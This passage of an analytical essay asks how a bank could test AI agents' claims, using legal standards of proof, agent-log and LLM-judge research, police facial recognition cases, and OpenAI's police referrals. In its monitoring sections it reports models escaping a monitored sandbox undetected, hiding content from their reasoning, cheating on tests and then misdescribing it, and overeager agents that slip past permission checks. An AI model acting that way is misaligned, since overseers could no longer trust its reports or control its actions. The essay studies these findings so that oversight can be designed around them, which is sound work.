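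For reports to the police, the bank doesn't have the data at all. It would need to know how often customers stage takeovers of their own accounts, but it may never learn the truth about most of the customers it suspects. If it reports only customers with high scores, and the police investigate only those, it will also learn nothing about the rest. The bank then can't test a stated probability of 95% that a customer took part, so it should rely on the fixed list here too.

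## Can an AI's claim be tested without cross-examination?

If the bank lacks the data to know how often a model's claims are right, it has to test the particular claim. A lawyer can test a witness's claim by questioning her, but Judge Furman's committee thinks nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The bank could instead read the record of what the AI system did, read or question the model's reasoning, or check the claim against a source that the system did not write.

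### Reading the record

The program that runs an AI agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the log of what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask whether someone who was not there can check such a log. They used language models to audit 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep only a log that the harness itself writes. Two models from different developers agreed on 15 of the 16, but no human annotator rechecked the finding.

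A log can mislead even if nobody tampers with it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects them and prompts the model to send one, but it records neither the model's reply nor the rejection. These rejections left gaps in the logs of 19 out of 28 runs with one model, with no sign that anything was missing. A US court might well admit such a log as a business record because software makes it routinely and at the time of the events, but the same routine process produced the gaps.

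A cryptographic seal shows only whether anyone has changed a log since the harness wrote it, so it can't detect a log that was false when written. Dai and colleagues added a seal to another harness and then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 logs passed the seal's check.

The main experiment measured how much a careful reader can learn from a log. Five harnesses each ran 14 software tasks twice, using Claude Sonnet 5. Three models from different developers then read the logs, along with the output of a failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, both from outside the harness. They had to name the fault the agent had worked on, quote their evidence and judge whether the log had been altered. For the last question, the researchers copied 115 logs and removed,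 rewrote or invented one entry in each copy. Human volunteers answered some of the same questions.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence that was corroborated | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
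| Human volunteers | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

The logs were useful, since models that saw only the final code named the fault in 17% of runs or fewer. But all three models overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points, even though the test was lenient. It counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything except the agent's own words, including tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations came from outside the harness, and 4 to 15% did not appear in the material at all. A bank therefore shouldn't let a model decide how well supported its own answer is.

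Readers were also poor at noticing alterations. Gemini flagged most of the altered logs, but it also flagged so many clean ones that its flags had a likelihood ratio of only about two. Claude did best, with a ratio of about ten. Even so, if one log in 100 had been altered, a flag from Claude would be correct about 9% of the time.

### A second record

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second log that the harness can't write to. A separate program records every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness starts and every file it changes. Software then compares the two logs entry by entry. The harness left out any entry found only in the second log, and invented or changed any entry found only in its own.

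To test this fairly, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before doing 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean logs. It also found tool calls missing from 15 of those logs, but these were real gaps left by SWE-agent. Because 84 logs is a fairly small sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%. Even at that rate, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 28, well above any reader's.

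An earlier test had weaker results. The software found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. The researchers had chosen in advance which text to exempt because a harness legitimately writes it itself. After they read the logs and added more exemptions, the software flagged only one unaltered log. A bank would have to develop its own exemptions and then test them on logs that nobody had used to write them.

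The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to invent entries that the software would miss. The original rules missed 35 of its 100 attempts, all because of the same gap. After a one-line fix, the rules caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but they also flagged two of 21 clean logs from one harness. All the runs were software tasks of at most seven minutes, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a bank's agent that runs all day. The method also requires whoever keeps the second log to be honest. The researchers could check this for the GPT-5.5 runs because the model's provider had stored its own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched.

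A faithful log proves that a message was sent, but the message may still be false. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by changing a failed software test's result to a pass before it reached the model. The harness's log and the recorded messages then both showed the false result. A second log revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed, because it had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which shows whether a program succeeded.

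Even a perfect record of the monitoring model's alert would prove only that the model raised it, much as the sister's remark after the car accident proved that she was conscious. To find out whether someone changed the phone number, the bank has to check the system where the change would have been made. Where possible, ordinary software should compare the alert with that system's record. When Dai and colleagues gave their model readers the second log, the readers were no better at naming the fault, and most of what they quoted from that log was the agent's own words.

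### Judges that trust a summary

Some claims are too complicated for a simple comparison, so the bank might have another model check them against documents. This helps only if that model uses the documents. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four AI judges, which are models that check other models' answers. The answers concerned 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Each answer wrongly cited the old standard as current. The judge saw the title, date and abstract of both standards and could infer the replacement from them.

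In some versions the judge also saw a line from a register of replacements. When the register was correct, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but looking up the register would have caught them without a judge. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the register, so it wrongly listed 24 old standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

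| Judge | Documents only | Register: "in force" | Register: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", marked as unverified | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The judges had the same two documents in every column, so adding the register made their judgments worse. They usually passed the wrong answer without comment. The third column is especially worrying because "no replacement recorded" was true, but only as a description of the register. The judges mostly treated it as information about the standard.

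Warnings helped three of the four judges, but they also brought back false alarms. From the documents alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly reported that 8 of 48 other standards had been replaced, when newer ones had only updated them. It made none of these mistakes when given the register, but made eight again when the warning was added. The warning seems to have made it trust the documents instead of the register, without getting it to weigh one against the other. When Shah and colleagues let judges report a conflict between the two, Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 errors, and the others for three or fewer.

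The losses recurred when the researchers deleted a different half of the register, but the two tests together covered only 36 replacements. None of the four judges was among the best models of late 2026. The task was also easier than many real ones, because a new standard often repeats much of the old one's title and abstract, while a contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes.

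A bank has many registers of this kind. A recipient may be missing from its list of suspected fraudsters only because nobody has reported him yet. A judge that sees "no reports found" beside another customer's complaint about him might ignore the complaint. The bank could ask the judge for a finding based on the documents alone, check the register separately and send any disagreement to an employee. Shah and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, but it would stop the register from influencing how the judge reads the documents.

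### Labels for untrusted sources

An agent also needs to give less weight to sources that have no authority over a decision. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested this with 450 tasks, such as sending a contract to the right person. Each prompt had enough good evidence to determine the correct action. They added one statement and varied only whether it was labelled as a trusted current record or an untrusted external note.

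Changing the statement's label altered the choices of five openly available models in 5.4% of cases when the statement pointed to a wrong action, and in 1.7% when it supported the correct one. Marking a misleading statement as untrusted corrected the model's choice in 4.0% of cases and made a correct choice wrong in 1.2%.

The label did not make the statement harmless, however. The models were wrong in 6.7% of cases without a misleading statement, 9.5% with an untrusted one and 12.2% with a trusted one. The 9.5% figure matters more, because following a trusted record is not obviously unreasonable even when other evidence contradicts it. Those prompts also contained a rule about which sources could determine the action. Without the rule, the models were wrong in 14.9% of cases with an untrusted statement. The rule helped some models much more than others, cutting the error rate from 20.8%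 to 2.7% for a Mistral model but making no clear difference for a DeepSeek model.

Bad evidence can also affect an agent's choice only when good evidence is missing. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an outdated preference listed four. A small Qwen model correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it chose two again. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of the comparisons. A bank that tested its agent only on complete files would miss this effect.

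These rates come from deliberately difficult prompts and mostly small, older models, so they don't show how often a current agent would make such mistakes. The sources were also only labels in the text, and independent annotators agreed with only 79% of the researchers' classifications of the evidence. Still, the results favour excluding a message over attaching a warning to it. If the bank doesn't want an outside message to determine who receives a payment, it should keep the message out of the step that chooses the recipient. The look-or-ask experiments support the same conclusion, since agents often accepted users' false claims about records they had not opened.

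### Reading and questioning the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the bank could read it to learn why the monitoring model suspects a takeover. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues considered this a promising but imperfect way to detect an AI system's intent to misbehave, and warned that it might not last. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) gave a reason for some confidence, since a model that can't easily control what it writes is less able to invent a story, a little like the shocked bystander who has no time to make one up.

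That reassurance has since weakened. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers conclude that written reasoning will become a poorer guide as models grow more capable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

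A Chinese news article on the institute's work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. The article also reports that newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do so over very long texts. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

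Training can also accidentally make the reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's full safety report. The run was small and separate from any released model. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

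These figures give a rough idea of how much it tells the bank when a model's reasoning mentions no shortcut. If a model that takes no shortcut never mentions one, such reasoning would have cut the odds of a shortcut about ninefold before the training, but less than threefold afterwards. An admission would still be strong evidence, so the bank should read the reasoning and act on anything suspicious in it, but it shouldn't treat the absence of anything suspicious as proof that the claim is sound.

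The bank could also question the model directly. AISI questioned models after finding that they had cheated on cybersecurity tests, for instance by taking actions the rules did not allow. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models did not consistently admit it, and described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some acknowledged the action but presented it as permitted. AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive, so some of these answers may have been mistakes about the rules. A wrong answer is no more useful to the bank if the model gave it in good faith.

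Watching only a model's actions has limits as well. AISI told models to try to leave a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitoring as a core part of oversight, and AISI doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

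### Which parts of cross-examination have a substitute

Cross-examination does several jobs at once, and some are much easier to replace than others.

| What questioning can reveal about a witness | Nearest substitute for an AI's claim | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Whether other evidence contradicts her | Software that compares the claim with an independent record | Well, if such a record exists |
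| How reliable she is on such matters | Tests on closed cases | Well for common claims, poorly for rare ones |
| What her belief depends on | Running the model again with one piece of evidence changed | Well, if the bank has access to the model |
| What she meant | Fixed fields for the event, account and time | Probably well for simple events |
| Whether she is sincere | Written reasoning and follow-up questions | Unreliably |

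The bank can run the monitoring model twice on the same account, with and without an anonymous complaint, whereas a lawyer can't make a witness see the accident again with a different car. If the model makes the claim only when the complaint is included, the bank knows that the model was largely repeating the complaint. Liao and colleagues' experiment works in much the same way, and Andrea Roth proposed giving the other side in court similar access. The comparison shows only what the claim depends on, so the bank would still have to find out whether the complaint was true.

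Furman's committee is right that nobody can cross-examine an AI process in the ordinary sense, but this matters less for claims about recorded events. If a model reports that someone changed a phone number at 9:02, the bank can check the login server's records without having to judge whether the model was sincere. Bellin's approach would therefore work well for such claims.

An AI's claim is harder to test when the model is the only source. If a voice model flags a call because the customer sounded as though someone was coaching her, and nobody kept the recording, the bank has nothing to check the flag against. The bank could measure the model's error rate on other calls, but it couldn't check what happened on this one. Keeping the recording would largely solve the problem, because an employee could listen to it.

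No recording can fully settle whether a customer staged the takeover of her own account. The bank can trace the missing money, but if it went to her brother, she may have planned the theft or he may have stolen from her. A model can list both possibilities but cannot establish what she knew. The customer can say what she knew, and the bank can still question her.

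## Do limits on machine evidence hold in practice?

The bank's rules would help only if its staff and software followed them. Police forces, AI companies and developers of software agents already let a machine's claim justify some actions but not others. Much of the evidence on the police and AI companies comes from individual cases, which show that a limit can fail but not how often. Researchers have measured failure rates for software agents, but most of the figures come from a company that sells such agents.

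### Facial recognition as a lead

Facial recognition software compares a photograph, often from a security camera, with a database of faces and lists the people who look most similar. Many US police departments tell officers to treat a match as a lead and find other evidence before arresting anyone.

Detroit had no specific policy on facial recognition when its officers arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. White (2024) reports that the software flagged his driving licence photo as a likely match for a man on the shop's video. A state image examiner picked him out of hundreds of possible matches, and a magistrate approved an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams later sued, alleging that a detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application. The examiner and the magistrate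 had both reviewed the match before the arrest, but the magistrate may not have known how weak the evidence was.

Departments with written rules also make such arrests. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 departments that use the technology, 23 of which supplied records detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. In 15 of the 23, officers had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, usually against the department's own policy. These figures count departments, not arrests, so the share of matches that lead to such an arrest is unknown. The Post found at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide, while the ACLU of Georgia puts the number at 14 or more.

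Christopher Gatlin's case shows how officers can appear to corroborate a facial recognition match without doing so. Under St. Louis's policy, a match "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". The software had named Gatlin from a blurry image of a security guard's attacker, who wore a hood and surgical mask. Detectives then showed a set of photos to the guard, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He first leaned towards another man, but a detective prompted him until he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

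Even a fair lineup adds little after a facial recognition search. Gary Wells, the psychologist who ran the mock-juror study on statistical evidence, told the *Post* that the software may find someone who looks so much like the culprit that a witness can't tell them apart. The witness and the software then make the same mistake, like two AI models with correlated errors. *The New York Times* reported a similar case in August 2025. New York police had arrested Trevis Williams after the software matched him and a witness picked him from a lineup, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described.

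A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. In July 2024, Miami police held Jason Vernau for three days because software had identified him in a video from a bank where someone had cashed a fraudulent cheque for $36,000. He was the man in the video, but he had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent the police the wrong clip. The police could have discovered this by checking the time of the transaction. A more accurate program would not have helped Vernau, because the error was in inferring that he had committed the fraud from the fact that he was at the bank.

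### Drug dogs and gunshot detectors

US courts let a drug dog's alert justify much more than a facial recognition match. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a dog called Aldo had alerted at the door of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo was trained to detect. Florida's highest court required the state to produce a set list of records, including how often Aldo had been wrong in the field. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It held that if a dog has done well in a proper certification or training programme, a court can presume that its alert gives probable cause for a search, though the defendant may challenge the dog's reliability.

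The Court trusted controlled tests more than field records because an officer who finds nothing can't tell whether the dog was wrong. The dog may have smelled drugs that the officer missed or that someone had already removed. But an alert to drugs that have been removed is still poor evidence that the car contains drugs now. A 2006 review by the Ombudsman of New South Wales, Australia, found that police located drugs in only 26% of the searches that followed an alert. A bank with a well-tested fraud model should therefore also record how often its alerts are right in use.

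Gunshot detectors are networks of microphones that alert the police when they pick up a sound like gunfire. Chicago's Inspector General examined about 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that the police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. Gunfire could have caused a much larger share of the alerts, since a shooter may leave before the police arrive and officers may not find any cartridge cases.

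The Inspector General also found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as a reason to stop or pat down people there. These officers were using a bare rate against an individual, much as the rodeo organisers would. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car leaving a street where a detector had just reported shots, but doubted that the alert alone would have been enough. One reason to treat dogs and gunshot detectors differently is that a dog points to a particular car, while a detector gives only a place.

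### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes escalating steps for dealing with users who may be planning violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. If the user has broken the rules, OpenAI can ban the account, and the user can appeal. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further, and they notify the police when they find an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI is also adding smaller automatic steps. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

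On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The previous June, OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the killer. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that an automated system had flagged the account, and that human reviewers found it broke the rules but saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that its threshold for a referral to police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Staff had considered a referral (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge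 shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that its leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention this disagreement. Outsiders would need the conversations to judge whether the threshold was too high or the reviewers misapplied it. OpenAI tried to keep the killer's chat logs secret and lost, as Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports. It also challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the case, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

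The threshold combined a requirement about the strength of the evidence ("credible") with one about when the harm would happen ("imminent"). Waiting can make sense if the harm is months away and the company will have another chance to act, but banning the account largely removed that chance because OpenAI could no longer see what the user wrote there. The killer had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the name became public. Holding a payment gives the bank time to gather evidence, whereas banning an account can make evidence harder to gather.

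O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria several months before her letter. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. Knowing the outcome makes that easier to say, and under looser criteria reviewers will also refer more people to the police who would never have hurt anyone.

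Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave almost no detail about those referrals. It did not say how many led to charges, how many accounts it had reviewed or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI did link to a report on one case, in which a Brazilian farmer had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators did not have the full conversation they needed to test the allegation.

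OpenAI reports child sexual abuse differently. It sends reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which, according to OpenAI, reviews them before passing them to the police. OpenAI doesn't have to find that harm is imminent before it reports. It made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, though one user can account for several. A similar centre for threats of violence would let OpenAI report a worrying account that doesn't meet its threshold for calling the police.

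### Permission prompts and automatic checks

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, it asks the user before running most commands. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both figures come from usage records. They don't by themselves show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless.

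An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, and in each session one ordinary request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is very large, although the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to promote.

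The automatic check is itself an AI model, and Anthropic restricts its input with something like a hearsay rule. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left these out to prevent the agent from persuading the check to make a bad decision. When it included them, the check became worse at handling actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. This supports excluding some statements instead of asking a model to discount them. The drawback is that the check has no way to distinguish a file or job name the agent found in a real search from one it made up.

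The check's first stage blocks anything slightly suspicious, and its second stage reconsiders what the first blocked. The first stage alone would block 8.5% of ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of overeager ones. With the second stage, the check blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions but misses 17% of overeager ones. Anthropic in effect chose a higher standard of proof for blocking an action, and accepted more misses to avoid interrupting users.

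The miss rate also depends heavily on the test. The table includes an independent test of deliberately ambiguous tasks, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

| Test of the automatic check | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data (1,000) | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study (1,053) | 11% | Not measured |
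| Real overeager actions (52) | 17% | Not measured |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff (10,000) | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Ambiguous tasks (253 actions) | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On the ambiguous tasks, the check blocked 19% of the dangerous actions and 19.8% of the harmless ones, so a block did not help distinguish the two. Most users' requests are probably clearer than those tasks, but a bank would need to test its own check on unclear instructions as well as obvious attacks.

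In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, an agent asked to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) might overwrite the history of a shared project. The mistake was about authority, so a higher probability that the facts are true would not fix it.

### What seems to make a limit hold

Detroit's settlement with Williams in June 2024 addresses several of these failures. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules, which the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* sets out. Officers may not arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They may not hold the lineup unless independent and reliable evidence already links the suspect to the crime. These rules would have prevented St. Louis detectives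 from arresting Gatlin the way they did. A bank could similarly refuse to count a confirmation obtained by showing someone the original alert.

Someone also has to be responsible for the decision and have time to consider it. Detroit police told Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that three people must now independently approve a match before officers use it in an investigation. That may help, but extra approvals can become a formality, as they often do for Claude Code's users. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single action. Plans may need more changes, but people probably also pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to hundreds of small ones. The bank should therefore have its employees review only closures and police reports, and let software handle holds.

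Breaking a limit must also have consequences, which are hard to impose if nobody finds out. The police complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". The *Post* found that only seven states have laws explicitly requiring the police to disclose that they used facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* describes earlier *Post* reporting that people often don't know the software led to their arrest. They then can't challenge the match, and a judge can't ask what other evidence the police had. Detroit agreed to a settlement, enforceable by a federal court for four years, that requires it to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. Only a count of wrongful arrests before and after the new rules took effect would show whether they work.

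Consequences can also push a threshold too far in one direction. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports 30 new suits over Tumbler Ridge. These suits give OpenAI a strong reason to report more users, but a user it wrongly reports may never learn why the police came.

Software can enforce some limits before anyone breaks them. Anthropic's automatic check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secret data outside the company. A user who wants such an action must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. But people can switch the limits off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The bank should therefore prevent both the agent and the employee handling a case from changing the requirements for closing an account, and someone outside the fraud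 team should regularly check a sample of closed accounts against the original records.

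## What courts have that an agent's permission check lacks

An agent's permission check lacks a court's procedures, even if it enforces a limit that nobody can switch off. A court hears both sides, takes time to deliberate and usually lets the loser appeal. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses.

### When doing nothing causes harm

A criminal court acquits when it is unsure, but the bank's agent may do more harm by waiting than by acting. This is why the threshold for holding a payment was only about 1% under the cost formula, and the threshold for a short lockout can be similarly low. If locking out an honest customer for an hour costs her $40, and failing to lock out an intruder costs $1,960, the threshold is a 2% probability that the user is an intruder.

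The law also lets officials act on incomplete evidence in emergencies, under standards that don't fit neatly on the scale from a street stop to a conviction. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana* (2026), a woman had told the police that her former boyfriend, William Case, threatened suicide on the phone, and that she then heard a pop and silence. Officers looked through his windows, saw an empty holster and what they took for a suicide note, and went in without a warrant. Case argued that they needed probable cause to believe he was in danger. The Court unanimously disagreed, because probable cause developed in criminal investigations and fits a rescue badly. It also criticised Montana's highest court for using a test that resembled reasonable suspicion. Officers need "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be, and once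 inside they may search only as far as the emergency and their own safety require.

A rescue can cause harm. The officers worried that going in might provoke a confrontation. After they entered, Case, who was hiding in a closet, threw open the curtain holding something that looked like a gun, and an officer shot him. He survived. The bank likewise has to consider the harm a lock might cause, such as leaving a customer stranded abroad without money.

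Civil courts have a slower emergency measure, the preliminary injunction, which orders someone to do or stop doing something until the trial. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), where the US Supreme Court held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was not enough to justify an injunction. That standard is much stricter than a 2% threshold, but an injunction may last for months and a lock for an hour. Federal courts also normally make the applicant put up money to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A bank could promise to pay the fees and losses that its mistaken locks cause, which would give it a reason to count the customer's costs as well as its own when it sets the threshold.

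### Who should bear the burden

The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants the step that is harder to undo, rather than on whoever wants the agent to act, because it isn't always clear what counts as acting. When a customer orders a payment and the monitoring model flags it, sending the money and holding it are both actions. The bank usually can't recover a transfer from a thief, so a specific warning is enough reason to delay it briefly. The delay does more damage as the customer's rent falls due. The burden should therefore move to the bank after a fixed time, so an unconfirmed hold should expire. If the bank wants to close the account, it should bear the burden from the start.

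Who holds the evidence also matters. The bank controls the login records, and the customer may have only her own word about what she did. Yao proposes that, in lawsuits over AI agents, courts could respond to missing or self-serving logs by drawing a conclusion against whoever controlled the logging, or by shifting the burden of proof to that party. A bank could adopt the same rule for complaints. If it kept no record of why its agent locked an account, it should treat the lock as a mistake.

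### When the AI is the suspect

The bank may want to pause its own agent because it suspects that the agent is malfunctioning or that an attacker controls it. Criminal law demands strong proof partly because wrongly convicting a person is a grave injustice. Pausing an agent by mistake does no comparable harm, and if the agent has access to every account, missing a fault could be extremely expensive. The standard of proof for pausing it should therefore usually be low.

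Aviation regulators can, in effect, ground aircraft on weak evidence and then put the burden of proof on those who want them back in the air. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model in March 2019, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. Perez notes that it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in 2020, but only after each one had received specified corrections.

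That reasoning is weaker when the things being stopped have less in common. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government soon issued a second order that did much the same thing. Copies of an AI agent are more like aircraft of one design than like different companies' rigs. If one copy makes a dangerous mistake because of a fault in the model, the bank has good reason to pause them all.

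A pause can be dangerous too. In 2013 a parked oil train caught fire above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Following railway instructions, firefighters shut down the locomotive, which had been supplying air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. A bank that suddenly switched off its agent might leave transfers half finished or lose its only system monitoring for theft. The bank should decide in advance which tasks the agent must complete, which it must cancel and who takes over.

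Courts also require someone other than the suspect to judge the evidence. Perez finds that AI laws often leave the regulated company to decide whether it must stop a system, and warns that an agent may corrupt the evidence against it. Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that qualified. This doesn't measure how well stops work in general, because a system stopped before it does harm is less likely to be reported. A bank should still let staff outside the team that runs the agent pause it, based on records the agent can't change.

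The operator of a paused system needs a way to object. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both for everyone. The government cited a way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding, and Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after the company trained a new safeguard.

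The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would set a timetable for such disputes. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. The company would have to obey at once, but it could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and receive a decision within five days. It could also seek review by a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system. Perez proposes that emergency orders lapse after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary.

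### Nobody argues the other side

In court, each side looks for weak points in the other's case, and the judge is supposed to favour neither. At the bank, a model produces the claim, the agent proposes an action, and a model may check it. The same model could do all three, and even models from different developers make many of the same errors.

Courts sometimes hear only one side before deciding. A magistrate normally hears only the police before issuing a search warrant, and the person searched can challenge it later. The bank can likewise place a hold without hearing from the customer first, because she can object within hours. Before it closes an account, the bank should ask the customer for her explanation and also arrange a separate search for evidence in her favour. A model from another developer could do this search, with access to the original records and instructions to find an innocent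 explanation. The bank would have to score this model on whether its objections were right, or the model might learn to object to everything. An employee whose bonus doesn't depend on how much fraud the bank stops should then make the decision.

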